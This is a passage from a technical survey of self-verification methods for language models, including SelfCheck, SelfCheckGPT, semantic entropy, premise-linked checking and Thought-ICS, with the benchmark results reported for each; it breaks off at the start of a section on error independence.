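Checking a solution by redoing it works only if the checker can solve the problem. As problems became harder, checkers rejected more of the correct solutions. In the hard set, 39.1% of these wrong rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own answer. SelfCheck runs the same risk, since a step regenerated incorrectly will contradict a correct original. But redoing one step from its premises is usually easier than solving a whole problem, which is the best remaining argument for regenerating steps one at a time.

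The share of wrong solutions that the checkers caught depended on which model wrote them. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. According to Zhou and colleagues, weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

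SelfCheck's 2023 results may not carry over to the mistakes of current models. Regenerating a step may also fail to expose a case that the original overlooked. If a step deals only with positive numbers, its target will probably mention only positive numbers, and the regenerated step will leave out negative numbers too.

Using a stronger checker also has limits. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose almost in line with the checker's ability to solve them, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%. The study's models were no newer than GPT-4o and the first Qwen3 models, so this limit is probably higher today.

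Reasoning models also redo steps without a separate checking prompt. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists recomputing an earlier step among the checks these models perform while they think. Unlike in SelfCheck, the original step is in the model's context when it recomputes. The model also may not recompute a step that needs checking.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the mistake, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The published figures imply that when the models' reasoning reached a wrong conclusion with no mistake planted, the final answer was right in at most 11% of cases.

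That gap overstates how much worse models are at catching their own mistakes, because a model's own errors come mostly from problems it finds hard, while planted errors can also appear in easy ones. But a model that makes a mistake on its own rarely recovers in its final answer, so reasoning models still need some form of separate check.

### Small pieces with stated premises

Recent systems have kept SelfCheck's short prompts more often than its regeneration stage. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then judged each module in a separate prompt, assuming the modules it relied on were correct.

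In one example, a proof showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} shows that this doesn't follow. The model found the mistake when the premise and the lemma were next to each other in a short prompt.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with judging the original proof in a single prompt. On solutions collected by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs, but using modules produced 28% fewer false alarms per proof. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without, and about three quarters of its objections were sound in both cases. Using modules requires more calls, but repeating the single-prompt check barely improved its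 results on these proofs.

Barkallah and colleagues also tried judging each original step alone, and judging each step alongside the whole solution. Both did worse than the full method, so a short prompt is not enough if it leaves out what the step relies on. This fits the 2023 comparison, in which selecting the premises seemed to help more than redoing the step.

A strict step-by-step check can reject correct reasoning. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that checking whole proofs caught 8 of 10 invalid research proofs, while strictly checking each step caught all 10 but failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

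Splitting a problem into parts can even make a strong model worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system that split symbolic mathematics problems, solved the parts and checked the results with algebra software. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model on its own solved all 20 every time. The test was tiny and too easy for the model alone, but it shows that a reliable checker can't make up for a bad split.

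*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, uses a broader form of regeneration. Its checker, which works separately from the solver, restates each claim, examines whether the cited steps support it, and then tries to derive the result another way or test it on special cases. Using a different method could expose the mistaken discount calculation that SelfCheck might repeat. For instance, a checker could take 20% off $96 and get $76.80, not $80.

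Checking only the written steps can also miss a step that was left out. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) planted five kinds of flaw in solutions to mathematics problems that include images. Several systems detected wrong or repeated steps with very high accuracy, but even powerful ones did only moderately well on missing steps. No system detected more than about a third of redundant steps, and most detected almost no swapped ones. SelfCheck can't regenerate a missing step, although it may detect the gap if the next step no longer follows from its premises.

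Outside mathematics, most of the evidence concerns direct checking. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the work of AI agents that use tools such as search. On more complex tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 2.9% in judging individual steps and by 16.8% in finding the first error. Regeneration may be a poor fit for many of the agents' steps because a model can't work out the result of a web search from the steps before it, whereas it can complete the square again from the equation alone.

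## SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with resampled answers

SelfCheckGPT also compares a draft with new versions, but the model regenerates the whole answer instead of a single step. Manakul and colleagues had a model respond to the same prompt 20 more times and scored each sentence of the draft by how well the new answers supported it. They wanted a check that needs no outside source and works even when users can see only the model's text, not its probabilities.

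Those probabilities explain why the method can work. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability, so nearly every sample will contain it. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the samples will differ.

### Scoring one sentence

The model writes the draft at temperature 0 and the samples at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. In the variant that worked best, a language model then reads one sample and one sentence of the draft and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. A program counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and takes the average:

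S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

Here x₁ is the value for the first sample and N is the number of samples. A score of 0 means every sample supports the sentence, and a score of 1 means none does.

Suppose the draft contains the false sentence "In 1905 Robert Koch won the Nobel Prize in Physics", and the model produces five samples.

| Sample | Text about the prize | Supported? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
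| 1 | Won the 1905 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine | No | 1 |
| 2 | Won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1905 | No | 1 |
| 3 | Won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | (no mention of a prize) | No | 1 |
| 5 | Received the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine | No | 1 |

The score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the sentence looks doubtful. Sample 4 only leaves out the prize, but it counts as much as each of the three samples that contradict the sentence.

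Manakul and colleagues also tried four variants that compare the texts without prompting a large model.

| Variant | How it scores a sentence |
|---|---|
| Text similarity | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the draft and from each sample, and measures how often the answers differ |
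| N-gram | Counts words or short word sequences across the draft and samples, and gives a high score to a sentence containing a rare one |
| Entailment | Uses a small classifier to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence |

The entailment classifier gives three probabilities: that the sentence follows from the sample (entailment), that it conflicts with the sample (contradiction), and that neither is the case (neutral). SelfCheckGPT ignores the third. The score for one sample is

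P(contradiction) ÷ [P(contradiction) + P(entailment)]

and the program averages it over all samples. This can exaggerate weak evidence. If a sample doesn't mention the prize, the classifier might put neutral at 96%, contradiction at 3% and entailment at 1%. The score for that sample would be 0.75, even though the sample has almost no bearing on the sentence.

### The 2023 test on biographies

In the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% to be partly wrong and 27.0% to be accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

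The first two columns of results give the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 73% at detecting false sentences and 27% at detecting true ones. The last column gives the correlation between the method's average score for a passage and the annotators' average.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own word probabilities (average) | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
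| Text similarity | 82.0% | 44.2% | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3% | 48.1% | 0.61 |
| Rarest single word | 85.6% | 58.5% | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4% | 67.1% | 0.78 |

Entailment and prompting were clearly the best, and looking for the rarest word did better than writing and answering questions. The scores for false sentences were high partly because GPT-3 had invented 32 of the passages completely. Manakul and colleagues also set a harder task, leaving out those passages and looking only for entirely hallucinated sentences. The prompting variant then scored 53%, compared with 30% for guessing.

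The samples were a good substitute for a reference text. When Manakul and colleagues replaced them with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the prompting variant's score for detecting false sentences hardly changed (93.6%), though its correlation with the annotators' ratings rose to 0.86.

Prompting was also the most expensive variant. Comparing every sentence with 20 samples took 38,160 yes/no questions, which cost about $200 with GPT-3 as the judge and $20 with ChatGPT. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave different verdicts on 18% of the same comparisons.

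### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares each sample with the draft. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced for short answers, instead compares the samples with one another. A program groups samples that mean the same thing and then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question. The formula is:

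SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Once the program groups the first two together, the probabilities are 90% and 10% and the entropy falls to 0.33. A user who can't see the probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead.

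Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the measure on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, with ten samples per question. Its area under the ROC curve, averaged over 30 combinations of model and test set, was 79%, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. Showing the model the other samples and some solved examples, then asking whether its answer was true, gave 70%.

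Long answers are harder to compare because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts, such as family in one and career in the other, and the difference would look like uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write six questions for each claim, and collected three new answers to each question. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method found errors better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Its mistakes came mainly from badly aimed questions, which are also a problem in Chain-of-Verification's planning step.

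### How the variants compare now

Bouchard and colleagues tested methods derived from these on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each request, they sampled ten more responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia.

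The table gives the range of the area under the ROC curve across the five models. For each method, Bouchard and colleagues tried several ways of measuring agreement, and the table shows the best results.

| What the method compares | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with whole samples | 72–79% | 67–72% |
| Each claim with a network of all claims in all samples | 73–80% | 66–72% |
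| Repeated answers to a question about each claim | 62–65% | 56–59% |
| Each sentence with whole samples | 65–72% | 57–67% |
| Each sentence with the closest sentence in each sample | 62–70% | 57–67% |
| Repeated answers to questions about each sentence | 65–69% | 55–63% |

Comparing each claim with whole samples, as SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant does with sentences, came within one percentage point of the best method for every model and subject. The network was about as accurate but needed more work. Sentences were harder to judge than claims, probably because one sentence can mix true and false claims. The study didn't include SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant, which performed best in 2023, so it doesn't show whether a large model would still judge support better than a small classifier.

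The scores are high enough for filtering but too low to settle whether a particular claim is true. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones. A user who wants a short, reliable text might accept that, but one who wants a full biography probably wouldn't.

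Five samples are usually enough. Going from one sample to three raised the area under the curve by 5 to 7 percentage points, while going beyond five typically added less than one point.

### No questions and no targets

SelfCheckGPT doesn't plan verification questions or describe targets, so it avoids two steps where the other methods can fail. It generates its samples using only the original prompt, so the draft can't influence them.

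Comparing an answer with resampled answers can also take fewer calls than Chain-of-Verification. For a biography with 25 claims, the version that Bouchard and colleagues recommend takes eight: one for the draft, five for the samples, one to split the draft into claims and one to rewrite it without the doubtful ones. A small classifier makes the 125 comparisons between claims and samples. Factored Chain-of-Verification would take 28 calls with one question per claim, although most of those calls produce a short answer, while each sample is a whole biography.

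However, the score shows only whether the model's answers are inconsistent. It doesn't identify the wrong part of a sentence or supply a correction, even when most of the samples contain the right answer, as in the Koch example. A verification answer in Chain-of-Verification or a regenerated step in SelfCheck at least offers an alternative to put in the draft. SelfCheck also fixes the target and the premises, so the two versions of a step probably address the same thing, whereas two freely written biographies may have little in common even if both are accurate.

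### Errors that every sample repeats

A false statement passes SelfCheckGPT's check if the model repeats it every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" three times. Noto is a footballer. SelfCheckGPT would give this answer a score of 0, the same as a well-known fact.

Such errors are common in some models. Darshan and colleagues took three samples per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked at the questions that a model got wrong all three times. At least two of the three wrong answers matched in 16% to 77% of these cases, depending on the model and the test set.

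Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition and counted an error as repeated only if the draft and all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. The area under the ROC curve for semantic entropy was 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on errors that repeated. Some gap is inevitable, because the errors were sorted by agreement and semantic entropy measures agreement. It is more worrying that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

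Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make the problem worse. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that the assistant version of Qwen3-14B gave ten samples with the same meaning on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version before that training. The effect was much weaker in other model families. When all the samples agree, resampling can't separate right answers from wrong ones. More randomness helped little in Liu's tests.

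Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy when comparing models. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that the leading recent models had high SelfCheckGPT scores but did less well on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test whether answers are true.

### True statements that look doubtful

The opposite failure is a false alarm about a correct statement. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998. Some samples repeated the full date and others gave only the year. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. Measured quantities can also cause false alarms. In the chemistry study, a check based on repeated answers flagged nearly all of one model's correct formation energies.

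In longer texts, a true detail may look doubtful because the model rarely includes it. Koch was born in Clausthal, but a short biography can leave that out. If only one of five samples mentions the town, the sentence about his birthplace scores 0.8, the same as the false sentence about the physics prize.

Bouchard and colleagues compared three ways of using the entailment classifier on claims, and their results suggest that no longer counting omissions against a claim would do more harm than good.

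| Effect of a sample that omits the claim | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as agreement | 63–73% | 62–66% |
| Depends on the small remaining probabilities, as in SelfCheckGPT | 68–79% | 65–70% |
| Counts as disagreement | 72–79% | 67–72% |

Counting omissions as disagreement worked best for all five models on both sets. False claims seem to be missing from the samples more often than true ones, so an omission is useful evidence on average, even though it sometimes counts against a true claim, such as Koch's birthplace.

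## What the methods assume about the order of steps

SelfCheck judges a solution one step at a time. This relies on Miao and colleagues' assumption that a solution is correct if every step is correct given the question and the steps before it, and the last step answers the question. The logic is sound because step 1 relies only on the question, so if it is correct given the question, it is correct. Step 2 relies only on the question and step 1, so if it is correct given those, it is correct too, and so on up to the answer.

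A wrong step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, reached the right answer to the question about dice even though two of the probabilities in its reasoning were wrong.

### One mistake and what follows from it

Suppose a café buys 8 boxes of 12 eggs and drops 16 of the eggs. It uses the rest to make omelettes with 4 eggs each, sells them for $6 each and pays $50 in other costs. How much money is left? A model makes a mistake in step 2 and then reasons correctly from it.

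| Step | Correct value | Right, given the steps before it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 8 × 12 = 96 eggs | 96 | Yes |
| 2. 96 − 16 = 84 eggs left | 80 | No |
| 3. 84 ÷ 4 = 21 omelettes | 20 | Yes |
| 4. 21 × $6 = $126 | $120 | Yes |
| 5. $126 − $50 = $76 | $70 | Yes |

As in the circle problem, a conditional check should report only the original mistake, here step 2, which is where the solution needs repair. With one contradiction, SelfCheck scores the solution at 0.54. If the check also counted the three inherited errors as contradictions, the score would be 0.04.

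The score therefore doesn't depend on how much of the solution a mistake invalidates. A mistake in step 5 alone would also give 0.54. Under the assumption, a single real mistake breaks the argument, so a strict rule would reject the solution. Miao and colleagues chose a softer penalty because the checks are sometimes wrong.

### What a conditional check leaves out

The assumption requires a "right" step to follow from earlier ones, reflect a correct reading of the question, and cover every case. SelfCheck tests only whether a second attempt at the same target gives the same result. It takes the target from the step itself, so a valid calculation in a wrong plan can pass, as with the discounted coat. A missing case can pass in the same way, for example if a solution to x² = 5x divides both sides by x and loses the answer x = 0.

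Ling and colleagues found that their own step-by-step checker missed an error caused by misreading the question. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies, and the task is to find how many pennies she has now. ChatGPT converted the quarters into 250 pennies, so it started from 267 instead of 17, added the gifts correctly, and got 313 instead of 63. The conversion is valid arithmetic, and every later step follows from it.

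Leaving out a premise has the opposite effect, making a sound step look wrong. Step 5 of the café solution needs the income from step 4 and the $50 from the question. If SelfCheck's information collection stage selects only step 4, the model has to subtract costs it doesn't know. It may reply that it can't, which counts as unrelated, or make up a figure, which will contradict the original step.

A step can also rely on the wrong premise and still produce the right number. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial school maths problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, two different quantities equal 21. A step that uses the wrong one still gets the right result, so a check that compares only results would pass it.

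Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic mistake and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs. The models were tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much about today's systems from the percentage, but the experiment shows that checking the arithmetic isn't enough to catch invalid working.

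### Claims in no particular order

Chain-of-Verification makes no assumption about order. With factored answering, the model answers each question separately, so the order of the questions doesn't affect the answers. This suits most of a biography, because facts such as Robert Koch's birthplace and the prize he won don't depend on each other.

Checking claims separately works less well when one claim relies on another. Suppose a draft reads, "In 1905 Koch won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Wilhelm Röntgen had been the first person to win it." Rewritten to stand alone, the second sentence becomes "Wilhelm Röntgen was the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics", which is true, so the check should reject the first sentence and pass the second. But if the model then changes "Physics" to "Physiology or Medicine", "it" refers to a different prize and the second sentence becomes false, because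 Emil von Behring was the first to win that prize. The model might correct this if it revises the whole text at once, but not if it revises each sentence in a separate prompt, as Dhuliawala and colleagues sometimes did with biographies.

In the café solution, the question "What is 84 ÷ 4?" would confirm step 3 without revealing that 84 is wrong. Asking how many omelettes the café can make would reveal the error, but only if the prompt also included the original problem.

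### Writing down what each step relies on

Ling and colleagues had the model state its premises as it wrote the solution, in a format they call Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then writes numbered steps, marking each with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. A separate prompt checks each step against only the premises marked for that step.

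The table shows how well ChatGPT recognised valid and flawed reasoning, averaged over six sets of problems.

| What the checking prompt contained | Valid reasoning passed | Flawed reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, everything before it, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, its stated premises, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
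| One step, its stated premises, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Cutting the prompt down to the stated premises raised the average by 12 percentage points, but only with a worked example in the prompt. Without one, the short prompt was barely better than guessing. Results varied by task, from 84% on GSM8K to 51% on joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suggest that the letter task was hard to check because each step depends on all the previous ones, which leaves nothing to cut.

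They used the checks to filter solutions more strictly than SelfCheck does. The model wrote ten solutions and judged each step three times, and the majority judgment decided whether the step passed. A program discarded any solution with a failed step and took a majority vote among the rest. This filtering slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. One reason is that it removed solutions with right answers but faulty working. In one such solution, ChatGPT correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches but didn't cite the statement that gave the 0.81.

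Natural Program works only if the model writes its solution in the required format. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the premises to an ordinary solution afterwards. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify that step. For each step, a model reads everything before it and lists the premises.

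Finding every premise matters more than avoiding extra ones, because a missing premise can make the step impossible to verify, while an extra one is only a distraction. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on the harder MATH problems. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% on both, but the small Qwen 2.5 7B found only 64% and 60%. Even a model that finds each premise 94% of the time, independently, would find them all in only 40% of solutions with 15 links between steps.

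Mukherjee and colleagues call a step with its own fault a native error. They call a valid step that relies on a wrong premise an accumulation error, like steps 3 to 5 in the café solution. A model looks for native errors, and a program then follows the links to find the accumulation errors.

The table shows the share of steps that each model classified correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. In the condition with premises, the model first selected the premises itself.

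| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Native error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The gains were largest on accumulation errors, where much of the improvement probably came from the program that follows the links. A conditional check doesn't test for accumulation errors, so the gains on native errors, 14 and 7 percentage points, better indicate how much premise selection could improve such a check.

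Showing only the premises also led the models to reject more correct steps. The effect was small for large models, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH solutions with right answers fell from 91% to 51%. Supplying reference premises instead of the models' own made little difference for the large models, so their remaining errors came mostly from judging the steps. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its premises in 4 and its error labels in 5.

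Factual answers can also have premises. To name the mayor of the town where Koch was born, a model first has to identify the town. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested whether models could map the links between steps in such questions. When the researchers supplied the steps and their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mapped the links with an F1 of 99% and Llama 3.1 70B with an F1 of 90%. When the models also had to work out the steps, Claude recovered 89% of the links and Llama 61%. On questions with four steps, Llama recovered only 34%.

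These results suggest it is better to check a written solution than to ask a model to plan the whole graph in advance, because a written solution already contains the steps.

### Checking in the order of the links

Once each step is linked to its premises, a program can sort the steps into a topological order, where every step comes after its premises. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks steps in such an order and stops at the first error.

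One of their tests uses number triangles, in which each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row before. The table shows a small triangle that starts with 2, 5, 1 and 4 and has a mistake in step B.

| Step | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 + 5 = 7 | Starting numbers | Correct |
| B: 5 + 1 = 7 | Starting numbers | Native error |
| C: 1 + 4 = 5 | Starting numbers | Correct |
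| D: 7 + 7 = 14 | A and B | Accumulation error |
| E: 7 + 5 = 12 | B and C | Accumulation error |
| F: 14 + 12 = 26 | D and E | Accumulation error |

The steps can be checked in the order A, B, C, D, E, F. They can also be checked in the order A, B, D, C, E, F, because D doesn't depend on C, but D can't come before B. In either order, Graph of Verification stops at B, after two checks.

The order of checking doesn't change the result of a purely conditional check. If the checker assumes that A and B are right, it will pass D whether or not it has already checked B, so SelfCheck can check all its steps at once. Checking in order saves calls when the mistake comes early and ensures that the checker accepts only premises that have already passed.

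A triangle with eight starting numbers has 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 49.5% when it checked the whole triangle in one prompt and 98.1% when it checked one addition at a time. F1 combines its accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy at finding the first error. With two starting numbers, which require only one addition, the two methods did about equally well. The test was ideal for separate checks because every planted mistake was a wrong digit in a sum, and each addition already contained the numbers needed to check it.

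Ordinary solutions don't come with such clear links. For these, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as one unit and showed the model all the earlier paragraphs in their written order, without selecting premises. On the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*, this gave Qwen2.5-72B an F1 of 75.2%, compared with 66.5% for Mukherjee and colleagues' method and 60.7% for checking the whole solution at once. On GSM8K, the figures were 80.3%, 74.1% and 75.6%, respectively.

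This seems to conflict with the finding that showing only the premises helps, but the two results use different measures. *ProcessBench* tests only whether a checker finds the first error, so it doesn't measure how well the checker recognises accumulation errors, where premise links helped most. Checking also stops at the first error, so no prompt includes a paragraph that the checker has already rejected. The comparison is also inexact because the figures for the premise method came from its developers, not from a new run. Still, when a solution is loosely written, showing everything before a step may be safer than relying on a model to pick the premises.

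### Going back to the first mistake

A check that finds the first wrong step can also guide the repair. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Thought-ICS that does this. The model writes one step per paragraph, and a program stops it after each paragraph, so the boundaries between steps are clear. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model identifies the first faulty step. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

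In one example, Qwen2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. Step 3 used the wrong method, but the model identified step 4 as the error. It redid the solution from step 4, kept the faulty method from step 3 and got another wrong answer. It then identified step 3 as the error, tried a different method and found the correct distance, 7. Across the experiments, a new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if the steps kept from the previous attempt contained no error.

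Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions covering mathematics, science and common sense. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points when an oracle with access to the correct answers indicated whether the model's answer was wrong. Part of this gain occurs because the oracle stops the process as soon as the model gives the right answer. Three of the sets were multiple-choice, so repeated guessing could also succeed.

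A fairer test of the step structure compares Thought-ICS with a version that had the same oracle but treated the solution as continuous text, so the model had to quote the faulty passage. Thought-ICS beat this version by about 1 to 12 points, depending on the model. Some of this advantage was practical. Attempts to locate an error failed 27% of the time in continuous text, often because the program couldn't find the quoted passage, but less than 1% of the time with numbered steps.

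Without an oracle, the model has to decide for itself whether its answer is wrong. In the best version, Thought-ICS-F, it checks its answer with factored verification questions, and its comments on what went wrong go into the prompt for the new attempt. The table compares this with Chain-of-Verification, which also uses such questions but rewrites the whole answer, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer. The figures, calculated from the published accuracies, are percentage-point changes from the first answer's accuracy.

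| Model | Chain-of-Verification | Self-Refine | Thought-ICS-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +6.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.7 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.1 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.2 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.2 | +14.8 | +15.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +3.7 | +19.8 | +22.2 |

Without the oracle, the six Llama and Qwen models lost most or all of their gain, but the two GPT-OSS models kept most or all of theirs. Thought-ICS-F did clearly better than Chain-of-Verification on Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and both GPT-OSS models, but clearly worse on the smallest Llama and Qwen models.

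The large gains on GPT-OSS probably have little to do with going back to the first mistake, since Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole answer, did almost as well. Samanta and colleagues turned off these models' usual private reasoning, and the first answers were only around 550 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Thought-ICS-F's checks averaged 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, enough to solve many of the problems again. Leaving the checks' comments out of the next attempt cut the gains on GPT-OSS by about half.

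The comparison also put Chain-of-Verification at a disadvantage, because its prompts contained each verification question but not the original problem, while the checks in Thought-ICS-F included both. A question such as "How many eggs are left?" can't be answered without the problem. Dhuliawala and colleagues designed Chain-of-Verification for facts that a model can recall from a question alone, and few steps in a calculation are facts of this kind.

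### When the written order is not the logical order

All these methods assume that a step relies only on earlier steps that the solution has not retracted. Reasoning models often violate this assumption because they correct earlier steps as they write. A model might calculate that 84 eggs are left and that they make 21 omelettes, then write, "Wait, 96 − 16 is 80, so it's 20 omelettes." The checker can't treat everything before the last step as correct, because the text now contains both 84 and 80.

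A conditional check would mark the 84 as a mistake and lower the solution's score, even though the model has already corrected it. Premise selection could link the new total to 80 instead of 84, but only if the model identifies the corrected version. Thought-ICS avoids the problem by deleting the faulty step, so the finished solution contains only one version.

People also find such reasoning hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a model's reasoning. Several couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or switched between lines of thought.

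Chen and colleagues built a tool for checking reasoning that runs from dozens to more than a hundred steps. It first sets aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It then uses Mukherjee and colleagues' method to link the remaining steps, checks facts with a web search and tests the logic with a solver, a program for formal deduction. Chen and colleagues chose the linking method partly for its 90% recall, but Mukherjee and colleagues measured that on ordinary solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, which are likely to contain far less backtracking than such long reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) addresses part of this difficulty with a prompt instructing the model to list every earlier sentence that a sentence uses, including distant ones.

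Another option is to ignore the exploration and check only the solution that the model presents at the end. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) does this and also tests whether every step in that solution contributes to the answer. One example task is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. One possible solution first states that there are always two values of x, then finds that only one is valid, and correctly answers 300. The paper classes this reasoning as imperfect because the answer does not depend on the false first statement.

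The same links could make a conditional check fairer. A program could start from the answer, trace back through the premises, and check only the steps the answer relies on. In the egg example, it would check the 80 and ignore the abandoned 84. But a missing link would do more harm here than in an ordinary check, because the program might skip the step that contains the mistake.

Even a perfect set of links describes only the written solution, and the model may have found its answer another way. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions with 10% of the text shuffled. On problems with 20 operations, it answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on intact solutions, but none of its written solutions passed the step-by-step check.

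## Does hiding the draft make the check independent?

Factored answering and SelfCheck both have a model produce a fact or step again without seeing the original. This context independence prevents the model from copying a mistake from the draft, but the checker's mistakes may still be statistically related to the draft's, so the check isn't guaranteed to have error independence. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Robert Koch won the Nobel Prize in Physics and writes this in a biography. If a new prompt asks which Nobel Prize Koch won, the model will probably answer "Physics" again, because it relies on the same memory.

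### What a match is worth

When a second attempt matches the draft, the chance that both are wrong depends on three numbers:

- e, the share of results in the draft that are wrong
- c, the chance that the second attempt repeats a wrong result
- a, the chance that the second attempt repeats a right result

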